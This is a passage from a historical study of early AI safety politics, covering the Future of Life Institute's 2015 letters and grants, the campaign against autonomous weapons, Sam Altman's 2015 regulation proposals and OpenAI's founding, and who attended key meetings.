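In the session on the intelligence explosion, where Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke, the organisers asked whether anyone could contain the resulting AI or make it friendly, and what people could do now to improve the odds. None of the questions mentioned law, though a speaker could have proposed regulation in reply, and Musk had already called publicly for some oversight of AI. The organisers assigned cars, weapons and trading systems to the lawyers, and superintelligence to the philosophers and computer scientists.

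### The January letter and its research priorities

FLI published the letter on 11 January with more than 70 signatures, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). By the end of the year it had over 8,600. The text, in FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and cheerful. The signatories wrote that AI was making steady progress and might help to end disease and poverty, and that researchers should study how to obtain the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They did not mention governments or regulation or use the word "risk", and they mentioned law only once, in a list of relevant academic subjects.

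Hibbard and Yudkowsky signed, twelve years after their argument on SL4. So did Ben Goertzel, who had rejected the Singularity Institute's "scary idea", and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory. People could sign without deciding whether the main danger was a faulty car or human extinction, or whether governments should act on either. The signatures are therefore good evidence that AI researchers now accepted safety as a proper research subject, but we can't infer their views on regulation from them.

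The document attached to the letter had much more to say about policy. In the version later published in a journal, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, listed legal questions that they thought deserved study:

- Which legal framework for self-driving cars and drone aircraft would best secure their safety benefits?
- Should the law treat AI separately from other software?
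- Should national standards settle how a machine weighs a small risk to a person against near-certain damage to property?
- Could anyone define autonomous weapons precisely enough to ban them, and enforce the ban?
- How should privacy law respond to machines that can interpret camera footage, phone calls and emails?

They also mentioned Calo's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission, as one way for governments to obtain expert advice. They did not endorse it.

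Russell and colleagues' criteria for judging a policy included whether inspectors could verify compliance, whether a state could enforce it, how much it would reduce risk, and whether it would avoid "stifling desirable technology development". Yudkowsky had asked for much the same things when he challenged Hibbard in 2003. He used them to argue that no good regulation was available, whereas Russell and colleagues treated whether a policy could meet them as an open research question.

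The document listed all of this under short-term priorities. For the long term, when AI might surpass people at most mental tasks, it had four headings: verification, validity, security and control. These are all engineering problems, namely how to prove that a system meets its specification, how to write the right specification, how to protect the system from attackers and how to correct it once it is running. Like the conference programme, the document therefore discussed law for the machines of 2015 but not for the future machines that worried MIRI and FHI.

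Russell and colleagues deliberately based their case for the long-term work on a modest claim. They wrote that the chance of building such machines only had to be "non-negligible", just as a small chance of fire justifies insuring a house. This is a good argument for a precaution that costs a few million dollars, but a poor one for a licensing system or a ban, which would cost far more and which a sceptic would reject unless the risk were larger. The argument could therefore persuade sceptics to support research without giving them any reason to support regulation.

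### Where the grant money went

On 15 January Musk promised FLI $10 million for research. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes him explaining that leading AI researchers had said safety was important and that he agreed with them.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) planned to spend about $6 million in its first round of grants, according to its call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015). FLI expected to give very roughly half to computer science, 20% to policy, 15% to law, ethics and economics, and 15% to education. It also invited applications for a policy centre that would compare global and national policies, mandatory regulations and industry guidelines, and monitoring of software, hardware, projects or individuals. These options covered nearly everything debated on the lists since 1999, including control of hardware. FLI expected the centre to spend most of its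 effort finding out which policies were best.

About 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million. On 1 July FLI announced 37 grants. It gave the total as $7.1 million in its annual report, but the amounts it listed there add up to $6.7 million.

| Kind of work | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 25 | $4.03 million | 60% |
| Oxford–Cambridge policy centre | 1 | $1.50 million | 22% |
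| Law, research ethics, weapons and economics | 4 | $0.46 million | 7% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45 million | 7% |
| Forecasting and strategy | 3 | $0.27 million | 4% |

Some projects could go in more than one row. Michael Wellman's study of trading programs counts as technical here, though he hoped it would help in designing market rules. On any reasonable sorting, technical work got more than FLI had predicted, policy got about the predicted amount, and law, ethics and economics got less than half the amount predicted for them. FLI had said the division would depend on the number and quality of the applications, so the result may reflect the applications it received more than its own preferences.

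The policy centre received the largest grant by far. Bostrom, who led the application, wrote that "unregulated and unconstrained development could incur significant dangers", both from what the technology could do and from bad actors, including irresponsible governments. He argued that policy had often come after powerful technologies such as nuclear fission, and that with superintelligence this would be too late. He proposed to develop and test "policy and regulatory approaches" in advance. This was a considerable change from the Singularity Institute's advice in 2000 to resist or evade regulation, though Bostrom had never shared that position.

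According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the $1.5 million grant would support both policy and technical research by a group that included computer scientists and mathematicians. In the same announcement, Cecilia Tilli of FHI said the programme was letting policy analysts "engage in the field for the first time".

The smaller grants included $116,974 for Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School in New York, to study who should be liable when an autonomous machine causes harm and to recommend policies. Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918 to study human control of autonomous weapons. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, received $125,000 to begin a code of ethics for AI researchers, a form of self-regulation. Seth Baum, a risk analyst, received $100,000 to model the steps by which people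 might build superintelligence. He planned to include the effect of government safety requirements, so his was one of the few projects that connected regulation with the most extreme danger.

Musk's money did not cover all the proposals the reviewers liked, so the charitable funder Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. In its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy worried that attention to AI safety might lead to "counterproductive regulation", although it expected the grants to make this less likely on balance. The phrase does not rule out useful regulation, but Open Philanthropy listed bad laws among the grant's risks without listing good laws among its hoped-for benefits.

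### The campaign against killer robots

The proposal for a weapons ban had a separate history. In 2009 Asaro, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) to seek international limits on military robots. Their concerns were almost the reverse of Yudkowsky's. Sharkey, for example, feared that robots were too stupid to tell soldiers from civilians, and the group also asked who would be responsible when a machine killed the wrong person.

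Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban in November 2012. The following April it joined ICRAC and other organisations to launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch had already helped win treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, so the campaigners knew how to lobby governments, which hardly anyone on SL4 had tried.

They could also take their demand to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which governments can add protocols on particular weapons. In 1995 they had added one against lasers designed to blind people. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the treaty's members held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then set up a formal group of government experts. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that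 a review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a treaty. Governments agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and did not settle whether it would be legally binding.

FLI and the campaigners came into contact early in 2015. Roff, a member of ICRAC, spoke about autonomous weapons at FLI's conference in Puerto Rico. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015) welcomed the January letter because the attached document included questions about such weapons. At the end of January Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch debated the subject at the AAAI's annual conference with the roboticist Ron Arkin, who thought machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers. Tom Dietterich, the AAAI's president and a panellist in Puerto Rico, moderated. In April Roff addressed the UN meeting, as did Stuart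 Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference.

The contact also affected the grants. Asaro and Roff, who led the two projects most directly about law, both belonged to ICRAC. FLI's research programme therefore got much of its legal expertise in its first year from people who had come to AI through arms control.

### The July letter

Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, announced the second letter on 28 July at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* that FLI had "helped organize" it. FLI hosted the letter and checked the signatures, but journalists had to ask Walsh for the press release. By January 2016, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015).

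The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defined autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". This included an armed quadcopter that hunted for people who fitted a description, but not a cruise missile or a drone whose pilot chose the targets. The letter described such weapons as feasible "within years, not decades", so its signatories, unlike the people who had debated superintelligence, did not have to persuade anyone to worry about the distant future.

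The open letter on autonomous weapons argued that if one major military power built them, the others would follow. It predicted that armies would soon mass-produce the weapons because they need no rare materials, and that some would reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. It ended by requesting "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The British campaign group Article 36 had brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013.

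The signatories treated the fact that autonomous weapons need no rare materials as a reason for urgency. In 1999 people on the Extropians list had started from nearly the same premise and concluded that a ban would fail. They could both be right, because a treaty might stop states from making autonomous weapons by the million, which would leave fewer to steal or sell, without stopping a small group from fitting a gun and a camera to a drone. The signatories pointed to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons as successes, but they did not explain how anyone would inspect a weapon whose autonomy lay in its software. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look the same from outside, and an army could change one into the other with an update. This is close to Yudkowsky's old complaint that inspectors cannot see what matters.

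Russell and Tegmark had recognised these difficulties in January, when they and Dewey listed how to define and enforce a ban among the questions for research. Nobody had answered those questions by July, but Russell and Tegmark asked for the ban anyway. Most arms treaties begin this way, with the details left to negotiators.

### Why the signatories asked for a ban only in July

| | January | July |
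|---|---|---|
| Danger | "Potential pitfalls" of AI | An arms race in autonomous weapons |
| Request | More research | A ban |
| Who would have to act | Researchers and their funders | Governments |
| Who would face new limits | Nobody | Armies and arms manufacturers |

The UN talks influenced the letter's timing. Walsh, quoted in Communications of the ACM (2015), said the organisers had submitted it to "help move the UN talks along". Governments were due to decide on 13 November whether to continue those talks, so a letter in July could still affect the decision. There was no similar deadline for advanced AI, because no governments were discussing a treaty on it.

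But the talks had already begun by January, when Russell, Dewey and Tegmark asked only whether a ban was possible. The weapons, the treaty and two of the three writers were the same in July. The talks therefore made the July request for a ban practical, but they can't alone explain why it was made.

A narrow target also made agreement easier. Selman's prediction in Puerto Rico supports this, because he knew his colleagues and said half a year before the letter that AI researchers might agree to ban lethal drones. The letter's definition clearly did not cover image recognition, language models or driverless cars. Nobody could have defined superintelligence, or the research that leads to it, as clearly. Still, the signatories did not say which weapons were "offensive" or how much human control was "meaningful". This vagueness probably helped them to collect signatures, but it left these difficult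 questions to the talks in Geneva.

Self-driving cars are a good test of both explanations. They were a narrow target too, and legislatures and road-safety agencies already existed to regulate them. Yet the January signatories and Russell and colleagues asked only which legal framework would best secure the benefits of self-driving cars, and did not call for any rule about them. Car regulation would have affected Google, which employed four of the eleven conference organisers, and Musk's company Tesla, whereas a weapons ban would have mainly affected armies and their suppliers.

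The July signatories were fairly open about how little they would give up under a ban. They wrote that most AI researchers had "no interest in building AI weapons" and did not want others to "tarnish their field" by doing so. Tegmark told a journalist, in remarks that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots quoted, that the experts who built the technology "don't want anything to do with this". The signatories also expected to benefit from a ban, because they feared that killer robots would cause a public backlash against AI in general. This was James Hughes's argument for moderate rules, applied to one use of AI.

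The signatories drew a line between AI research and AI weapons and asked the state to act on the weapons, which fits what Gieryn called protection of autonomy. That does not make them insincere. Chemists who opposed poison gas were also protecting their profession's reputation, and they were right about the gas. But the July letter did not ask for binding rules on the researchers' own work, so it is not a counterexample.

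A ban might also have been more burdensome than the signatories assumed. They compared themselves to chemists, but the treaty on chemical weapons obliges ordinary chemical companies to declare some of what they make and to admit international inspectors. A ban on autonomous weapons, if enforced as seriously, might bring inspectors into companies that make drones or vision software. The letter does not mention inspections, so we cannot tell from the signatures how many researchers would have accepted them.

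Money is a less convincing explanation for the January letter, although some of its backers did benefit financially. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), the version that *AI Magazine* printed in December, lists ten AI researchers and company founders as authors. Four of them, Russell, Dietterich, Selman and Francesca Rossi, received grants totaling about $843,000, an eighth of all the money awarded. But Musk announced his donation after they had signed, and he said their agreement persuaded him to give.

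The remaining possibility is that the organisers avoided regulation in January because they first had to win over AI researchers. Much of the evidence supports this. They filled the committee with respected AI researchers, including both chairs of the sceptical AAAI panel, and wrote a letter about benefits that avoided alarming words. Russell and colleagues complained that people had called their concerns "anti-AI", and they "vigorously" rejected the label. That would have been harder if they had also asked for restrictions on AI in the same document. Selman's account of his colleagues' mood in 2009 shows what the organisers had to overcome.

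The Future of Life Institute wrote in its annual report that the success of the January letter had prompted researchers to work with it on two more, the weapons letter and one led by Brynjolfsson on inequality and the digital economy. The organisers could risk a more controversial request because they had found that thousands of researchers would sign a letter about the effects of their work.

The organisers said they aimed to draw attention to the problems of advanced AI and attract talented people to work on them. They did not write that they had left regulation out for tactical reasons, and few of them may have wanted any. A group that included Hibbard, Yudkowsky and Google's general counsel would have struggled to agree on a law.

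They also had no law to propose. ICRAC had begun its work six years before the July letter, and since then lawyers, campaigners and diplomats had developed the terms and arguments for a ban and put it on the UN's timetable. Russell and Walsh could add the authority of AI researchers to a demand that others had prepared. The nearest equivalent for advanced AI was probably Hibbard's draft law or Grant Wilson's proposed treaty, and no government had taken up either. When FLI offered up to $1.5 million for a policy centre, it was offering to fund the kind of preparation that the weapons campaigners had already done.

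## Sam Altman's call for regulation and the founding of OpenAI, 2015

Between FLI's two letters, Elon Musk and Sam Altman were preparing a letter asking the US government to regulate AI. Altman was president of Y Combinator, a Californian company that funds and trains start-ups. He had called publicly for regulation in March 2015, but in June he proposed holding the letter back until he and Musk had started an AI laboratory. They announced the laboratory, OpenAI, in December. It is unclear whether they ever released the letter.

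### Musk's early calls for oversight

In *Book excerpt*, a chapter from her history of OpenAI, Hao (2025) traces Musk's interest to Demis Hassabis, who told him in 2012 that AI might threaten humanity and that moving to Mars would be no escape. Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it. The following year he quarrelled with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who thought that machines surpassing humans would be the next stage of evolution. Google then bought DeepMind.

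In October 2014 Musk told an audience at MIT that he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight of AI, perhaps both national and international, to prevent anyone from doing something very foolish. He did not propose a particular rule or agency. He also compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", which got more attention than his comments on oversight.

In *Complaint*, the document that opened his first lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Musk (2024) says he also argued for regulation in private, at a 2015 meeting with President Obama where he explained the dangers of AI. He thought Obama understood, "but regulation never came". This is one side's account, and it leaves out what kind of regulation he wanted. If it is accurate, Musk was asking for regulation in the same year that he signed and funded FLI's call for research, which did not mention regulation.

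### Altman's post of March 2015

In late February 2015, Sam Altman published a post about the danger of superhuman machines. VentureBeat reported that he called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept that such machines would be dangerous and then dismiss them as impossible or very distant. A week later, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he wrote that the United States and all other governments should regulate the development of such machines. He thought they were probably still decades away.

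Altman wanted a new American agency because, he wrote, the government had "broken all trust with the tech community", presumably referring to Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about surveillance. He generally thought governments over-regulated technology, but he made an exception where human survival was at stake. He cited as a precedent SILEX, a privately developed method of enriching uranium with lasers, which the US government had classified.

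| Proposal | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Observe progress | Regulators look for groups that are training a powerful AI or getting help from one; companies periodically show what their systems can do |
| Require safeguards | Beyond a checkpoint, developers use computers cut off from networks, approve each round of self-improvement and let outsiders review some code |
| Restrict the first superhuman AI | It must not harm humanity, and may do nothing except detect similar projects |
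| Fund research | Governments pay groups that comply, especially those working on safety |
| Plan for the long term | People work out how to live with such machines, perhaps by merging with them |

Some of these ideas avoid objections that Yudkowsky had raised in 2001. He had doubted that inspectors could tell from a program's structure whether it was safe. Altman's regulators would instead look at what a system could do, and companies could keep their methods secret. The requirement for human approval resembles Yudkowsky's own "improvements counter", but it would be legally binding. Altman expected such safeguards to prevent accidental errors at most, because people would always be the weak link, but he thought they were worth trying.

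Altman's rule for the first superhuman AI is much closer to what Yudkowsky had feared from Congress. Altman took part of it from Asimov's "zeroth law", which forbids a robot to harm humanity, and admitted that nobody knew how to make a machine obey it. Until somebody learned how, the rule would amount to a ban. A ban might be sensible, but Altman did not say he was proposing one. The rule would also allow the machine only to look for rival AIs. Companies would have little reason to pay for such a machine, and Altman did not explain who would act on what it found.

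Altman had a good answer to the old argument about hackers in basements. He thought a well-funded group was more likely to succeed than a "lone wolf in a garage". He also thought most investors and large companies did not want to break major laws, and as the head of Y Combinator he knew how investors behaved. Finney had argued in 2000 that secrecy would slow illegal projects, and Altman argued that a law could also deprive them of money.

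Altman was less convincing about foreign competition. He thought "a little bit of regulation" would not make American companies lose their lead, but requiring them to do their most advanced work on isolated computers and wait for approval at every step is more than a little. Stricter rules would depend more on other governments passing similar ones, and he did not discuss how to achieve that.

Nor did Altman explain how regulators would find the projects they were meant to watch. He discussed computing power only in a footnote about when superhuman AI might arrive. There he assumed that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and that an average neuron fires five times a second:

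10^14 × 5 = 5 × 10^14 signals a second

If each signal counts as one operation, this is half the limit in Hibbard's draft law of 2003. But Altman used his figures to think about dates and did not suggest regulating computers above a certain speed.

### The people who read his drafts

Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of the two posts and gave special thanks to Dario Amodei. Three of the seven, Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, had taken part in the October 2013 discussion of MIRI's strategy. The others included Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, and colleagues from Y Combinator.

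A plan for state regulation therefore circulated inside the AI safety network before the public saw it. Muehlhauser had not mentioned governments when he described MIRI's work in 2013, but he was now reading a proposal for a new government agency.

It does not show that the three agreed with the proposal. They may have encouraged Altman, tried to soften the post or only corrected his account of the technology. Later that year Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky worked, was worried about bad AI laws.

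### The regulation letter

According to Musk's complaint, Altman asked him later in March whether he would help draft an open letter to the US government about AI. The two began writing it and approaching influential people in technology and AI to sign. Musk did not name these people or quote the letter. In April Hassabis wrote that he had heard from several sources that Musk was drafting a letter to the president calling for regulation of AI, so it was probably addressed to Obama. Altman's post is the best guide to what the letter might have requested, since he suggested the letter in the same month.

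Musk defended the idea to Hassabis, the head of a leading AI company. He wrote that regulation, if done well, might "accelerate AI in the long term". Without the reassurance of oversight, he argued, an AI might cause great harm and the public might then want research banned. James Hughes had been making this argument to transhumanists since at least 2002.

Five days after writing to Musk, Hassabis announced the first meeting of an ethics board that Google had promised when it bought DeepMind. Musk joined the board and hosted the meeting at his rocket company, SpaceX, but later called the board a façade intended to slow down any regulation. If Musk was right, this was a clear case of self-regulation used to keep the state away, an example of what Gieryn calls the protection of autonomy. The short interval is weak evidence for this, however, because Google had promised the board long before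 anyone drafted the letter, and Hassabis could hardly have organised the meeting in five days.

The complaint also states that the letter appeared on 28 October 2015 with more than 11,000 signatures, including Musk's, Stephen Hawking's and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's. Musk's lawyers probably confused it with one of FLI's letters, which all three men had signed. A petition of that size to regulate AI would have been major news.

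### The emails of May and June

In an email to Musk on 25 May, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman wrote that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn as much as successful start-up employees. Altman added, "Obviously we'd comply with/aggressively support all regulation." Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation."

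Yudkowsky had reasoned in much the same way in 2001. But if AI cannot be stopped, there is little point in banning it, and Altman had not asked for a ban in March. Governments might still be able to inspect AI projects and slow some of them down. Altman apparently saw no conflict between regulating AI and believing it could not be stopped, since he offered to support regulation in the same email.

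His next proposal, on 24 June, was more detailed. The laboratory would try to "create the first general AI", make safety "a first-class requirement" and begin with seven to ten people. When it was not obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, five governors would decide. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz as governors.

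Lastly, in the email published by Internal Tech Emails as *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, Altman recommended waiting for the laboratory "to get going" before releasing the letter. He could then release it with a message that, now that they were starting the laboratory, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed for safety. He was happy to leave Musk off the list of signatories, and suspected that more people would support the letter once it was released. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

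The Verge took this to mean that the laboratory would write a letter. But Altman called it "the regulation letter", as if Musk already knew about it. That fits the complaint's account that they had been working on it since March. Altman's remark about future support suggests that some people had been reluctant to sign. Musk may have been reluctant too, or Altman may have thought the letter would do better without him.

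Over the next few months Altman suggested several internal controls. In October he proposed a "Safety Board" that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. He and Musk would be its first members. In November he planned to have the bylaws require the directors' consent before anyone could release technology that might endanger humanity.

These controls were a form of self-regulation and much weaker than what Altman had wanted from governments in March. The laboratory's leaders would have judged their own work, and only when they were about to release something. The safeguards he had called for in March would have applied during development, which matters if an AI can do harm before anyone decides to release it.

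OpenAI's announcement on 11 December promised research that was "free from financial obligations" and would benefit humanity. It did not mention regulation.

### Why the letter had to wait

The simplest explanation is that building AI took priority over calling for its regulation. Altman and Musk postponed the letter as soon as they had agreed on a laboratory, and their later emails are mostly about money, staff and competition with DeepMind. Musk's complaint partly supports this explanation, because it describes the laboratory as his next step after Obama failed to act. But the complaint doesn't give the month he met Obama, so that failure may have come after the agreement on the laboratory. In court, Musk stressed a personal motive. Fortune (2026) reported that he traced the whole story of OpenAI to Page calling him a "specieist", someone prejudiced in favour of humans.

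If OpenAI did replace the letter, FHI's 2013 model of an AI race suggests that the change was for the worse. At values of capability and enmity that give two teams a 50% chance of disaster, adding a third team lowers every team's safety from 1/2 to 1/3 and raises the chance of disaster to about 67%. But the model assumes a single winner, while OpenAI's founders hoped for many AIs that would keep one another in check.

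Altman's emails fit a plan to both start the laboratory and call for regulation at least as well. He offered to support regulation when he first proposed the laboratory, and a month later he postponed the letter without cancelling it. Starting the laboratory first also made some sense, because critics would have found it harder to call the signatories "anti-AI" if they were building AI themselves. A letter from a working laboratory would also have been a clear counterexample to the autonomy form of boundary-work. This reading would be much stronger if there were evidence that Altman released the letter once OpenAI was running.

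Musk later suggested a less flattering explanation in a lawsuit that, as Hao describes it, portrayed Altman as having mirrored Musk's opinions on AI to win his trust. Altman had a reason to please Musk, since he wanted Musk's money and reputation for the laboratory. His promise to support "all regulation" also placed no immediate limits on him, because no government regulated advanced AI. The message he planned to attach to the letter would have been good publicity for the laboratory.

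The March post is the best evidence against this. Altman published it more than two months before he proposed the laboratory and, by Musk's account, before they discussed a letter. He may already have hoped to impress Musk, but he could have done so with a few sentences about the danger. Instead he published a detailed plan, admitted its weaknesses and asked for rules that would have applied to start-ups like those he funded.

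The emails show what Altman told Musk, but not what he privately believed. Applying Gieryn's method would mean comparing the emails with what Altman told people who disliked regulation, such as other investors. The closest comparison is his public post, where he also supported regulation.

Both sides in the lawsuit also had reasons to be selective. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman had broken his promises. OpenAI (2024) published its own collection of emails, with a timeline that starts in November 2015, five months after Altman suggested delaying the letter. A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the trial was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its original mission, so the verdict does not settle why Altman suggested the delay.

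Altman's later behaviour is mixed and doesn't help much either. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports that OpenAI lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act, while Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Altman had talked with the White House about tools for slowing AI development if necessary. By then he was running a large company with products to sell, unlike in March 2015.

Altman probably meant to pursue both the letter and the laboratory, and the laboratory got ahead because it was easier to start. It needed a few rich people and a small group of researchers, whereas the letter needed prominent signatories and then a government willing to act. Yudkowsky had given much the same reason in 2008 for preferring local strategies to political ones.

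### The response to OpenAI's launch

OpenAI's launch worried some people who shared Altman's and Musk's fears about AI. In *Should AI Be Open?*, Scott Alexander (2015), a blogger with many readers in the AI safety circle, objected mainly to the plan to give the technology away. FLI republished the essay on 17 December, although Musk was FLI's largest donor.

Altman had told the journalist Steven Levy that OpenAI's work would be available to everyone, and that many AIs together could stop the occasional bad actor. Alexander replied with a story about two developers. Dr. Good tests her AI until she is confident it is safe, while Dr. Amoral wants only to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes her discoveries, Dr. Amoral can download them and skip the tests, so the most careless developer in the world would determine how fast AI advances.

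Alexander thought openness would make sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, because the main worry would then be who controlled it. Even then, he argued, the government could break up a company that became too powerful or pass "complicated regulations" against people who used AI to exploit others. He thought giving everybody a copy would not help if AI improved very quickly, because events would soon be beyond anyone's control.

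Alexander therefore trusted the state to handle the danger of too much power in too few hands, which OpenAI's founders gave as their reason for building AI. The Singularity Institute, by contrast, had held in 2001 that regulation would do more harm than good. To deal with Dr. Amoral, however, Alexander relied on much the same hope as Yudkowsky had, that the ablest researchers would understand the danger and join the careful side. Altman's March proposals for checkpoints and outside reviews were aimed at people like Dr. Amoral, so Alexander's story supports those rules more than he acknowledged. He feared instead that competition had already become too intense for cooperation, and wrote that OpenAI looked like "an act of desperation".

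On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded to his OpenAI colleagues an email from an unnamed correspondent who cited Alexander's essay and warned that publishing everything might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, the laboratory's chief scientist, replied that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, not that OpenAI had to share its science. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed in his reply.

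This was more guarded than what Altman had told Levy three weeks earlier, though the founders did not plan to keep it secret. In March Greg Brockman, another founder, proposed telling *Wired* that OpenAI might not immediately share a dangerous technology. In these messages all three men assumed that OpenAI would decide when to stop sharing, and none mentioned a regulator.

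## Who was in the rooms and who was not

OpenAI's founders expected to decide among themselves when their work had become too dangerous to share. Some critics see the same habit throughout early AI safety, with a narrow group of technologists defining the problem and giving the state little part in solving it. Participant lists can show how narrow that group was, but not whether a broader group would have viewed government differently.

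### Counting the participants

Usable lists of participants exist for three meetings. AAAI names the 25 members of its panel on long-term AI futures. For the 2007 Singularity Summit, Emerson (2007) announced 17 speakers in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, and the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* adds Kurzweil and the investor Steve Jurvetson. For the Puerto Rico conference, the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) has biographies of 77 people. The 2007 Summit is a good Summit in which to look for interest in policy, because Hughes spoke there about licences.

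Each person counts once by profession and once by employer, based on their main work at the time, not their training. Students count under their subject. Founders of AI companies and staff of AI safety institutes count under AI and computing unless they clearly worked in another field. FHI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk count as parts of their universities. AAAI published only its panellists' names, so their jobs come from their public careers.

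| | AAAI panel, 2009 | Summit speakers, 2007 | Puerto Rico, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People counted** | 25 | 19 | 77 |
| AI and computing | 25 | 11 | 39 |
| Natural science and mathematics | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Philosophy and ethics | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Social science | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Law | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Business, philanthropy and other | 0 | 6 | 13 |
| **Employer: university** | 23 | 4 | 43 |
| **Employer: company** | 2 | 10 | 24 |
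| **Employer: non-profit or other** | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The lists contain 113 different people, counting only once the five AAAI panellists and three Summit speakers who also went to Puerto Rico. Three were lawyers: Calo, Vladeck and Walker. None of the 113 was a serving official or represented a trade union. Nor did any of them represent civil society, defined here as working mainly for a group that speaks for the public or for people affected by a technology. This definition excludes MIRI and FLI.

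Some of these people could have been classified differently. Howie Lempel, who worked for GiveWell, was on leave from law school, and Peter Thiel had a law degree but ran a hedge fund. Three people in Puerto Rico had left government jobs: Vladeck; Walker, a former federal prosecutor; and Charina Choi, who had moved from the White House science office to Google. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, also worked for the United Nations on a seismic system for verifying a nuclear treaty, so he had some experience of how states check on one another. Vladeck had spent over 25 years with the litigation group of Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, and Heather Roff belonged to the arms-control committee ICRAC, but both had university posts by 2015.

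Counting James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey and Geoff Anders of Leverage Research, a small institute whose subjects included psychology, would raise the number of social scientists at the Puerto Rico meeting to nine. Counting Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist, would give the AAAI panel one. The Puerto Rico figure for AI and computing is the least certain, and would be nearer thirty without company founders, managers and people whose work borders on other sciences. The list is also imperfect, because seven people in the Future of Life Institute's group photograph have no biography, and five people with biographies are missing from the photograph and may not have come.

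None of these changes would affect the main result. AI researchers and computer scientists filled the AAAI panel and made up the largest group at the other two meetings. The Puerto Rico conference was much more varied than the AAAI panel, but eleven people there were from Google, including DeepMind, and three were from the legal profession, one of whom was Google's lawyer. As far as the biographies and programme show, nobody at the conference worked in Asia, Africa or Latin America. The gap is awkward because so many arguments against bans had depended on what other countries would do.

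Few people would expect many lawyers at a meeting about AI. But the biologists at Asilomar in 1975 had lawyers with them.

### Four ways of being left out

The AAAI panel lacked some kinds of specialist, clearly because the organisers never invited them. In their interim report, the chairs explained that the panel's purpose was to bring together "thoughtful computer scientists". One of its three subgroups spent months on ethical and legal questions without an ethicist or a lawyer, and concluded that it would be valuable to involve some. The closest the panel had to a legal specialist was Edwina Rissland, a computer scientist who studied legal reasoning.

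Trade unions are a less certain example. In Puerto Rico the organisers set aside three hours to discuss how to gain the "economic bounty" of AI while limiting harm to the labour market. The seven speakers and panellists named in the Future of Life Institute's programme were four academics who studied economics or business, a McKinsey director, a machine-learning researcher and the co-founder of an AI company. None of them represented workers. There is no sign that the organisers invited a union, though the guest list would not show an invitation that was declined.

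Apart from Calo's opening talk, the three lawyers in Puerto Rico had slots only in the session on law and ethics. This was partly good organisation, since the economists also spoke mostly about their own field. The lawyers were free to join the general discussions and the breaks, but the people who knew most about making and enforcing rules had no scheduled part in the session on the intelligence explosion.

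A third group got a hearing but failed to persuade. Hibbard's opponents on SL4 read his proposals closely and answered them, and Hughes put his case to a full hall in 2007. Losing an argument is hardly exclusion, though it becomes more like exclusion if the winners then stop listening. Hibbard went to Puerto Rico, where his biography mentioned his book on ethical AI but not his campaign for regulation. The programme put Yudkowsky on a panel but not Hibbard, but it named only 29 of the 77 people there, so this is weak evidence that anyone meant to keep him quiet.

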